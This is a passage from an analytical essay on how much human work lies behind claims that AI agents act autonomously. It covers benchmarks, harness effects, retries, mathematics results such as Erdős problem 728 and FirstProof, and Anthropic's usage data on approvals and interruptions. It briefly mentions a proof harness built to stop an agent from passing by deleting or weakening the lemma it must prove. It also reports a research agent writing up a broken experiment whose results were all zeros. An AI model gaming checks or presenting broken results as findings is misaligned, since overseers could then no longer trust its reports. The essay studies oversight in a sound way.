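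*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects collected from freelancers who had already been paid for the work. The projects come from fields such as animation, architecture and game design, and each includes a written brief, the files needed for the work, and the freelancer's finished version. Human evaluators compare the agent's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The score is the share of projects that pass.

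When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These projects are closer to ordinary work than a coding puzzle is, but people do much of the work before the agent starts. A client has decided what to buy and explained it in writing, and someone has gathered the files. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded work that requires teamwork or interaction with clients, such as tutoring. The score therefore can't show whether an agent would notice an ambiguous brief and ask about it.

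The format can also lower an agent's score because it doesn't allow revisions. A freelancer might send a draft, hear that the logo is too small and fix it in five minutes, but an agent that makes the same mistake in the index may fail the project. A client who gave one sentence of feedback might find more than 41 percent of the results acceptable, but the agent would then have had human help.

### When the user is part of the test

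Some benchmarks let the agent ask questions, but another program answers them. In tau-bench, the agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, and a second language model plays the customer, using a script that the agent can't see. For example, the customer might want to exchange a lamp for a brighter one, or get a refund if there isn't one.

The designers treat the customer's answers as part of the environment. This is reasonable, because a human employee would also have to ask which lamp the customer had bought as part of the job. It would be different if the customer explained which database command to use, since that is advice on how to do the work.

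Even so, the convention hides how much the agent relies on other people. An agent that asks two questions gets the same score as one that asks twelve if both complete the exchange correctly. In a usage log from a real product, each answer would be a human input. A later version of the benchmark, tau²-bench, also lets the simulated customer act, for instance by turning off flight mode on a phone when the agent asks. If a real customer did that, a person would have done part of the repair, though the company running the service would not have paid anyone for it.

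A simulated customer that answers every question clearly and never loses patience also makes the job easier than many real customers would. Two agents can therefore be compared fairly only if they get the same customer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the customer in every test. Haiku was also one of the agents under test, so in some runs the same model played both customer and agent.

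An agent can receive hints before the conversation starts. One of tau-bench's official harnesses, for example, gives the agent worked examples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that the airline examples overlap with the benchmark's own test tasks. The agent may therefore have seen part of the answer, even though nobody helps it during the run.

### How far the harness alone moves a score

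Researchers can measure the effect of a harness (the software around a model, often called a scaffold) by changing it while keeping the model and tasks the same. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9 percent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison of six harnesses on 100 coding tasks, in which a single model's scores differed by up to 44 percentage points. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study that found differences of up to 28 points on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants.

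In other tests, the choice of harness had almost no effect on scores. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the scores of two of its three models barely changed. Across all the runs, the task explained 32 percent of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. The harness had more effect on the number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used. One model, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another.

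Part of the disagreement is noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found that changing only the harness moved GPT-4o's score by 26.7 points, which was only 4 of 15 tasks. Repeating one unchanged test of another model moved its score by 13 points, or 2 tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) used repeated runs and found that, on one set of hard tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of about 13 percent of tasks at the median, as did rerunning the same harness. A difference between single runs may therefore be due to chance rather than a better harness.

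Noise does not explain every difference in scores, however. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also cites a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a complete one. The 54-point difference came from work that people did before the run.

Harness effects also seem to shrink as models improve, at least on standard coding tasks. In figures that *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the harness, while the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The second range is narrower even though it combines two versions of the model. But *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* cites a comparison of ten models in which better models gained more from a good harness on open-ended work with whole code repositories. If that holds up, the human-built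 part of the system matters most for the long, loosely defined work that people have in mind when they call an agent autonomous.

### Changing the harness during a game

A harness can also change during a run. In spring 2025 Joel Zhang, a software engineer who did not work for Google, livestreamed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, a 1990s role-playing video game. His harness read information from the game's memory and gave the model a description of the map. It also let the model call separate copies of Gemini, one instructed to find routes and another to solve puzzles that involve pushing boulders.

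Gemini chose the moves, but Zhang kept changing the harness during the game. He said the changes improved the model's general reasoning and included no walkthrough. The closest he came to a specific hint was telling Gemini that, because of a bug in the game, it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) says this first playthrough took 813 hours and treats it as a development run. In a second playthrough, with the final harness fixed from the start, Gemini finished in 406.5 hours. Google calls the second run fully autonomous.

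By the usual rule for benchmarks, the second run was without human intervention, since nobody changed anything during it. But its harness contained what Zhang had learned from watching the first run. An instruction to talk to a character twice gives the model the same help whether Zhang adds it mid-game as advice or includes it from the start as preparation.

The halved playing time therefore reflects Zhang's work as well as Gemini's. Testing the same harness on a game Zhang had not prepared for could help separate the two contributions. The route-finding helper might still be useful there, but the hint about the key would not. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the playthrough as a benchmark or compare it directly with Claude's attempts at Pokémon, because the two models had different tools and information.

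### What retries do to a success rate

An agent that fails a task can often try again, and the arithmetic is the same as for a robot's retakes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 40 percent of the time has about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of succeeding at least once in five attempts and about a 1 percent chance (0.4⁵) of succeeding all five times. A publisher could truthfully report any of these three numbers. The strictest measure is the chance that every attempt succeeds, which tau-bench reports alongside the single-attempt rate.

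The formula is usually too optimistic because attempts at the same task are not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it has an even chance on each attempt at the mixed tasks. Its single-try rate is then 50 percent, and the formula predicts 97 percent after five attempts. But retries help only with the mixed tasks, so the real figure would be about 66 percent:

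⅓ + ⅓ × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.66

METR runs each task six times but uses all the results, not just the best one, so this effect does not raise its horizons.

Whether it is fair to count the best of several attempts depends on how the user would identify the best one. If the agent is looking for a mathematical proof, a proof checker can test each attempt and pass on the first valid one. The retries then belong to the system, and the user supplies the extra computing time. The same applies to code if the agent can run the tests itself, although code that passes its tests may still be unfit for use.

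If only the benchmark's designers have the answer key, they can see that one of the five attempts was right, but a user would have five answers and no key to check them against. Picking one at random would bring the success rate back to 40 percent. To get close to 92 percent, a person would have to read the answers and recognise the right one, and the score doesn't count that work.

An imperfect automatic checker falls between these cases. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also 10 percent of wrong ones. If the agent is right 40 percent of the time, about 87 percent of the answers that pass are correct. On a harder task, where the agent is right only 1 percent of the time, about 9 percent of the answers that pass are correct. With enough retries, an answer will almost certainly pass, but on the harder task it will usually be wrong.

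Some work has no automatic checker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Letting each model produce fifty designs might turn up a good one, but METR's researchers would have to read all fifty to find it.

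## Choosing problems and selecting answers in claims of autonomous research

When a company announces that its AI solved a research problem autonomously, it usually means that nobody supplied ideas between the system receiving the problem and returning an answer. People may still have chosen and worded the problem, discarded the failures and recognised the success. These steps take expertise, but a count of interventions during the run doesn't include them.

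### Erdős problem 728

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems Paul Erdős posed. In January 2026, problem 728 became the first that mathematicians regarded as fully solved by an AI system working autonomously, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026).

The problem concerns factorials. If a + b = n, then a! b! always divides n!. Problem 728 asks how far a + b can exceed n if a! b! only has to divide n! (a + b − n)!. The proof shows that for any constants 0 < C₁ < C₂ there are infinitely many examples with

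C₁ log n < a + b − n < C₂ log n

The question has easy answers if a and b can be very large, so the proof also requires both numbers to be smaller than n by a fixed proportion. Whether there is anything difficult to prove therefore depends on how someone words the question.

Kevin Barreto ran two AI systems on the Erdős problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Barreto announced a proof on January 4. The website's wording of the problem was vague, so it was unclear whether he had solved the version Erdős intended. People on the site's forum worked out which version that was and classed the result as partial. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the forum's version. The model's answer was yes, and Aristotle produced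 the new formal proof on January 6.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Deciding what the problem meant | Forum participants |
| Judging that the first proof fell short | Forum participants |
| Asking for a stronger proof | Barreto |
| Finding the argument | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Writing the formal proof | Aristotle |
| Checking the logic | Lean |
| Searching for earlier solutions | A forum participant called KoishiChan |
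| Simplifying the proof | Boris Alexeev, by running Aristotle again |
| Writing a readable version | Sothanaphan, with ChatGPT |

For a while, some people thought the second proof relied on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant it couldn't be called autonomous. Barreto explained that it didn't, and the mathematician Terence Tao vouched for the result. So the forum's test was whether a person had contributed mathematics to the proof. Whether anyone intervened depends on where the run begins. If each request starts a new run, no one did. If the run began on January 4, the forum's verdict and Barreto's second request were interventions, because without them the work would have stopped at a partial result.

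Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. It could not have replaced the forum, because a person has to decide whether that statement is the question Erdős had in mind.

KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was credited with solving, found none this time. A few days later Carl Pomerance, who had published on closely related questions in 2015, replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his old argument, and then did so. The proof was new, but an expert could reach much the same result once someone pointed him to the problem. Readers also can't tell from a single success how often the same systems fail without a list of all the Erdős problems people had tried them on.

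### Aletheia's two answers

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set research problems that they have solved but not yet published. It released its first ten problems on February 5, 2026, and the solutions on February 13. On its website, the project asked for proofs produced "in an autonomous way", with no human supplying any mathematical idea or helping to isolate the core of the problem.

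Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent that generates, verifies and revises proofs, in FirstProof. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that it solved six of the ten problems with "autonomy in the strictest sense", defined as "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions. The team pasted in the problems unchanged. Another Gemini model, following a prompt fixed in advance, then checked each proof and repaired any it considered fixable. The team did not ask Aletheia to clarify steps they found hard to follow.

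However, the team ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different base models, and then chose a "preferred solution" for each problem. They say this choice "admittedly draws upon our own expertise".

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
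| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Version A solved four problems and version B five. Somebody who picked between the answers by tossing a coin would end up with 4.5 on average:

3 + 3 × ½ = 4.5

The other 1.5 problems came from knowing which answer to pick. The team thought that First Proof's rules allowed experts to select the best of several attempts, but warned that this offers "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's ability. The advantage is modest with two attempts but grows quickly with more, as it does with retries in benchmarks. The team published both sets of results, so readers can use four, five or six.

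Feng and colleagues treated a solution to problem 10 differently, describing it as "not strictly autonomous". Two of their colleagues had produced it by sampling outputs from the public Gemini 3 Deep Think model and joining the best ones. The distinction is reasonable if the question is who did the mathematics, because the two colleagues' choices shaped the proof itself, while the choice between A and B came after both proofs were finished. It matters less to a user, who needs an expert to choose in either case.

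Problem 7 shows how hard the choice can be. Version A's proof used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without establishing the conditions under which the rule holds. The automatic check had marked this proof as fixable and revised it, but the error remained. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used both answers to test another automatic checker. The checker rejected the flawed proof in nine of ten runs and eventually confirmed the valid one, after wrongly flagging two possible errors. These results are promising, but people had first cut the flawed answer down to one of its two arguments and added a condition to the problem, so that the test would target the real error.

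Experts disagreed about version B's proof for problem 8. Three outside specialists accepted it before the deadline, but a mathematician at Google had doubts, and the team then asked more people. The reviewers largely agreed about the mathematics but differed over whether a proof with sketchy steps was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's standard for calling it correct.

Aletheia discarded some failures without help. On four problems, both versions returned nothing rather than a bad proof, in one case because the automatic check had rejected version B's attempt. The team sees unreliability as the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics, and suspects that many researchers would accept fewer solutions if those were more accurate, because experts have limited time to check them.

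InfoQ (2026) reported that Aletheia produced its candidate proofs "completely autonomously". That is accurate for the candidates, but Aletheia's score of six out of ten came after people had chosen among them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) distinguishes Aletheia's autonomous work on four Erdős problems from its semi-autonomous work on another, then reports the six out of ten as a result on the "FirstProof benchmark". FirstProof's organisers had not intended the first batch as a benchmark.

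### First Proof's second batch

Other entries to the first batch were harder to interpret. OpenAI stated that it ran its model "with limited human supervision" and sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had seemed fruitful in earlier attempts. The host of the blog Silicon Reckoner, introducing Tamara Kolda's guest post *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, quotes this statement and calls such input strictly against the project's rules. Such a suggestion need not contain new mathematics, but it takes a mathematician to see which failed attempt is worth retrying, and that judgement may be much of the work on a hard problem. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers sometimes found it hard to tell how much the AI had done alone and how much mathematicians had coaxed out of it.

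For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, set out the differences:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone | Teams whose systems used only public models |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof |
| Human input during the run | Discouraged but not checked | None allowed after the start |
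| Time limit | About a week | 24 hours |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees per answer, who did not know which system wrote it |
| Autonomy, in the organisers' words | "Not verified" | "Near-guaranteed" |

Four systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses built by university teams, returned 39 answers. The referees passed at least one answer on seven of the ten problems. A pass meant that the proof was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. On two more problems, the best answer needed major revisions.

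Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best single system got six or seven basically right. Running all four cost about $9,100, only $117 of it for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Somebody who paid for all four would still have had to find the correct solutions among 39 answers, a job for which First Proof recruited 30 experts.

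The organisers' preparation still affected the results. They chose problems that their authors had already solved in at most eight pages, so every question had a reasonably short answer. Nobody can guarantee that for an open problem. They also tried candidate problems on several models and kept ten that those models could not solve, which made the test harder than a random sample of such problems would have been. By contrast, a company that looks through its AI's results and announces the best one makes the AI's success rate look higher.

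The organisers also helped a little during and after the runs by trying to fix small formatting errors in the answers and by retrying problem 6 separately to get ChatGPT's answer. "Near-guaranteed" seems a fair description.

The largest human contribution to three systems' answers to Problem 2 was a published proof, which doesn't appear in any log of interventions. The problem was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had answered after working on it, off and on, for about four years. The three systems solved the variant by adapting his proof. One followed it line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing him. Nobody helped the systems during the test, but they did not have to find the central idea themselves.

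### Late 2026: "no human input" and "guided by"

Two later announcements described the human role very differently. In October 2026, Anthropic published an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, that refuted a long-standing hypothesis about how slow any such algorithm must be. Its post, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. In December, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, who was also on the Aletheia team.

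The Anthropic result may well have been more autonomous, as its description suggests, but the phrases "no human input" and "guided" don't show which system needed more help because they describe different parts of the work. "No human input" applies to finding the core algorithm, which is only part of producing a finished paper, and people could still have picked 3-SAT as the target. "Guided" could mean that Pagano chose which case to attack, or that he told the agents every day which ideas to drop.

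Some systems now pick the problem as well. On October 26, 2026, developers started three runs of the research agent *Infinity Machine* (2026) and did not intervene in any of them. They told it to find an open problem in mathematics, quantum information or theoretical computer science and improve on the best known result. In the first run, which took 1 hour 42 minutes and cost $9.86, the agent chose a problem about codes and found a code with 223 words. It had first taken the record to be 215, but an automatic audit found a public code with 223, so the agent reported a tie. Although the agent chose the problem, people had restricted it to problems where a program can check the answer exactly, which excludes most research. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, lists identifying questions that are important "rather than merely tractable" among the things human scientists still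 do better.

### A proof checker in place of an expert

With a reliable automatic checker, nobody has to choose between answers. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) describe Aria, a system they built to write proofs for Iris, a library programmers use to verify software. They removed the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (small theorems) in Iris's four core modules and had Aria write new ones. Aria proved every lemma in about 380 hours (16 days) of model time, and the only human action required was starting the campaign.

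Aria needed 0.51 retries per lemma on average, so the harness rejected about 2,170 attempts, and no person had to read them. The proof assistant Coq checked every proof, so these retries don't inflate the result. Kan and colleagues also included every lemma with a complete original proof in the modules, so they didn't select lemmas that favoured Aria.

Much of the human work had gone into the harness. Its main parts each prevent a problem that might otherwise have required a person:

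| What the harness does | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Returns the failing line, the error and the remaining goal | The model having to guess what went wrong |
| Stops any proof step after 300 seconds | One endless step holding up the whole campaign |
| Checks that the lemma is still there and unchanged | The agent passing by deleting or weakening what it should prove |
| Bans commands that compile the project | Leftover files that a person would have to clear |
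| Allows up to 30 retries, each with the earlier errors in view | Somebody having to restart failed attempts |

Once people have automated a rescue in this way, a count of interventions no longer includes it. The automation is a gain because the harness is reusable. The team ran it on 217 lemmas about the Rust programming language, and Aria proved all of those too.

Experts had also decided what to prove. They had refined Iris for more than a decade, and each lemma came with an exact statement, the definitions it needed and the knowledge that a proof existed. How experts divide the work into lemmas seems to affect Aria's success rate. On three modules of the Coq version, with 49 lemmas, Aria succeeded on 75.5 percent at the first attempt. An unfinished version of Iris for Lean splits the same material into 72 smaller lemmas, and Aria succeeded on 90.3 percent of those at the first attempt.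 Kan and colleagues credit the smaller steps, although the change from Coq to Lean may also have contributed.

### Papers picked for peer review

The proof checker Coq can't check whether a paper is worth publishing. The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, automates computational research from the first idea to the finished manuscript. In 2025 the company submitted three papers written by the system's second version to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sakana's staff had looked through the generated papers and chosen the three they thought best.

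One in three is therefore the success rate among papers that people had already selected. If they chose the three from 30 papers, and the other 27 would have failed, the system's own success rate was one in 30. The accepted paper is just as good in either case, but a laboratory using the system would have to read 30 papers instead of three.

Selecting the best of several runs improved the results of a similar system. In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had the system write papers on ten machine-learning topics without human input. Single runs produced eight valid papers, with an average quality score of 4.03 out of 10. When they ran the system three times on each topic and kept the best-scoring paper, they had a paper on all ten topics and the average score was 5.62.

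### Seven degrees of involvement

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of human help during a run. Their system works through 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the citations. They ran the same ten topics in each of seven modes, which differed in where human input arrived, for a total of 70 runs. The input was scripted in advance rather than given live. In the table, "accepted" means a score of at least 5. Acceptances are counted here out of all ten topics, including those without a valid paper.

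| Mode | Where input arrived | Inputs | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Pre-Experiment | Literature, hypothesis, design | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Analysis, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| Gate-Only | Literature, design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| CoPilot | All six of the stages above | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
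| Thorough | Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot did best by a wide margin, with about a quarter as many inputs as Step-by-Step. Most Step-by-Step inputs were simple approvals, while CoPilot's came at stages that required a decision. The counts are uncertain because the paper's text gives different figures from its table, with 19 inputs for CoPilot and 29 for Step-by-Step, perhaps because the text includes pauses that the table leaves out. CoPilot has fewer inputs in both the text and the table.

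Chance could account for some of the differences. The best of three random draws from a normal distribution lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, so the gain from keeping the best of three papers suggests how much scores vary between runs:

(5.62 − 4.03) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.9 points

An average over eight papers would then shift by about 0.7 points (1.9 ÷ √8) by chance. This rough estimate suggests that CoPilot's 3.2-point lead over Full-Auto is real, but Gate-Only's one-point lead may not be.

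The evidence that extra approvals do harm is weaker. Step-by-Step also covered CoPilot's six stages, and according to the paper, each mode received the same input at the stages it covered. Step-by-Step should therefore have done about as well as CoPilot, unless the extra approvals made the results worse or CoPilot's extra pauses helped. Liu and colleagues argue that approvals at unimportant stages "add noise without information", but they don't test this separately.

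A well-placed input can make a failed experiment usable. On one topic, the system had to compare methods of cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model will perform on new data. In Full-Auto mode, the experiment was broken and gave a result of zero for all eight methods. The system wrote the paper anyway, and the paper passed the system's check for invented numbers because the zeros were real measurements. In CoPilot mode, the script included an instruction to make sure that the methods gave different results. The experiment then produced usable comparisons, and the paper's score rose from 4 to 8.

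## Approvals, questions and interruptions in agent usage data

Liu and colleagues decided in advance where human input would reach their research system, but with a commercial agent the users decide this, and the provider can only infer from its logs how much they helped. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to do so, based on millions of interactions with the company's models.

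### One turn in a thousand

Anthropic measured turns in its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it. A session is one continuous use of the program and usually contains several turns. Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a login page. The agent works for 40 seconds, asks which browser the user has, gets an answer and works for another three minutes. The session has two turns, separated by the user's answer.

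The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic's headline figure is the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds. It nearly doubled in three months, to over 45 minutes, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

Anthropic chose the 99.9th percentile because the longest turns come from the most ambitious uses and may show where autonomy is heading. That is a fair reason, but such turns are rare. One turn in 1,000 is about one session in 250, assuming four turns a session, which Anthropic later found to be typical. Others have described the result more broadly. Digital Watch put rising "AI agent autonomy" in its headline and credited the long runs to "top users", although the percentile ranks turns, not people. A user with one 50-minute turn may have had hundreds of short ones.

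The 99.9th percentile of turn length also moves when the mix of users changes. Suppose people start a million turns a week and 1,000 of them last more than 45 minutes, which puts the 99.9th percentile at 45 minutes. If new users then add a million short turns, only one turn in 2,000 lasts that long, and the percentile falls even though existing users have changed nothing. This may have happened when the figure declined somewhat after mid-January 2026. Anthropic's suggested reasons include a doubling of the user base and people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

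The length of a turn also depends on how fast the agent generates text. Anthropic sells a mode that is 2.5 times as fast, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the agent did nothing but write. Waiting makes turns longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code use at companies, found an agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

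### Fewer interventions per session

Anthropic also found that, among its own employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled.

The second number makes the first more convincing, because results would probably have got worse if people had merely stopped paying attention. But the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, and Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and which attempts succeeded.

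The number of interventions per session also depends on how much work people do in each session. Suppose an employee does two jobs in one session and intervenes three times in each job, which makes six interventions per session. If the employee starts opening a new session for each job, the figure falls to three. Anthropic also doesn't specify in its post whether clicking "yes" to a proposed action counts as an intervention, and people can do that dozens of times in a session.

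### Approvals and interruptions disagree

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40 percent.

Interruptions went the other way. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 percent.

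So experienced users give the agent more autonomy if we count approvals and less if we count interruptions. To see by how much, take a session with four turns of ten actions each, and assume that everyone who doesn't use full auto-approval approves all 40 actions. (This exaggerates the approvals, since users can also allow some kinds of action in advance.)

| Average per session | New users | Experienced users |
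|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 80% × 40 = 32 | 60% × 40 = 24 |
| Interruptions | 5% × 4 = 0.2 | 9% × 4 = 0.36 |

Approvals fall by a quarter and interruptions rise by 80 percent. A metric that adds the two would fall by about a quarter, because approvals are so much more common that interruptions hardly affect the total.

Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one when the agent proposes it and rarely has to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, and if it is right, neither the number of approvals nor the number of interruptions alone measures how closely people supervise.

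Other explanations are possible, and Anthropic raises some of them. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks. They may also have longer turns, which leave more time for an interruption. For example, a user who interrupts 5 percent of one-minute turns does so once every 20 minutes of work on average, and a user who interrupts 9 percent of two-minute turns does so about once every 22 minutes. The rate per turn can therefore nearly double while the rate per minute falls slightly.

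The experienced users are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared 152 days later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic could check this by comparing their first 50 sessions with those of less frequent users.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent that is not failing. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent. But in 7 percent the users already had enough help to carry on, in another 7 percent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 percent they had changed their minds about what they wanted. Experienced users interrupt 9 percent of turns. If the same shares apply to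 them, they interrupt about 3 percent of turns to correct or inform the agent.

### When the agent asks

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and on the most complex tasks it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its stops, and the five most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | What the user contributes |
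|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference or a technical decision |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Information, and perhaps the work of collecting it |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Something missing from the instructions |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | Access that the agent lacks |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Consent |

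We can count an agent's stops to ask questions as human help. The user's answer changes what the agent does next, so it is an intervention in the usual sense, and without it the agent might have stalled or made a mistake. Feng and colleagues would take this view, since their scale ranks an agent that consults its user about preferences as less autonomous than one that only needs approval. Anthropic likewise describes the agent as limiting its own autonomy when it asks.

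Asking a question can also be read as a sign of good judgment. An employee told to "clean up the customer list" should find out whether to merge the duplicates or delete them, and few managers would call that a lack of independence. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and notes that stopping to ask is also, in a sense, a way of exercising agency.

I think whether a stop counts as human intervention depends on what the agent asks for. Approvals, vague requests and many choices between approaches concern what the user wants, which even a more capable agent couldn't work out alone. Together these make up 59 percent of the stops. But if the user has to run a test and paste in the result, a person is doing part of the job. Some of the choices may also be technical decisions that a better agent would make alone.

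The increase on complex tasks suggests that the agent can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree, but Anthropic warns against overstating this. Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and a feature that has it present a plan before starting may affect the count. The share of users' answers that changed the agent's plan would be more informative, much like the figure Senator Markey wanted from the robotaxi companies. It would still need careful interpretation, because a user who accepts the agent's suggestion 19 times out of 20 may prevent a disaster the other time.

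The choice between these readings affects the headline figure because a question ends a turn. For example, an agent that guesses which duplicates to delete will have a longer turn than one that asks.

### What "73 percent" can mean

Anthropic's customers also build their own agents on its models through its public API. Anthropic can't reliably link these customers' requests into sessions, so it studied individual tool calls instead. A tool call is one use of a tool by the agent, such as running a command or sending an email. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of 998,481 calls, with their surrounding text, by whether a person appeared to be involved. Claude classified 73 percent of them as appearing to have a human in the loop in some way.

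When Anthropic's staff checked the classifier, its judgments that no human was involved were nearly always right, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. For example, an agent moderating an online forum reads messages from people who aren't supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. If one in ten of the classifier's findings of human involvement were wrong, the 73 percent estimate would fall to about 66 percent.

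But people can also be involved where Anthropic can't see them. InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents help delete unused code, other software checks the changes, and the teams that own the code then review them. A log of the agents' actions might not record that review. So 73 percent is an upper bound on the involvement visible around each call, but not on all human involvement, because people may have later reviewed work that came from some of the other 27 percent of calls.

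The 73 percent figure includes actions where a human was involved "in some way", which can be much looser than approving them. It is a share of calls, not of agents or customers. Suppose one engineer supervises a coding agent that makes 730 calls, while 27 other agents make 10 calls each with nobody involved. A human is in the loop for 73 percent of the calls, but 27 of the 28 agents run alone. Anthropic acknowledges that agents that make many calls in a row, as in software work, count for more in its sample.

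The same weakness affects a comparison between easy and hard tasks. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users may bring the harder tasks. Both reasons are plausible, but if a person approves the plan for a compiler and reviews the finished program, a classifier applied to a single call in the middle may not detect the approval or the review.

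### Who decides, and who is at the keyboard

Anthropic's June 2026 follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, measured steering more directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

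Separate shares are useful because a combined share would depend on how finely the classifier divides the work. In a session with five decisions of each kind, the user would make 4.5 out of 10, or 45 percent. If the classifier split the same execution work into 20 decisions, the user's share would drop to 30 percent.

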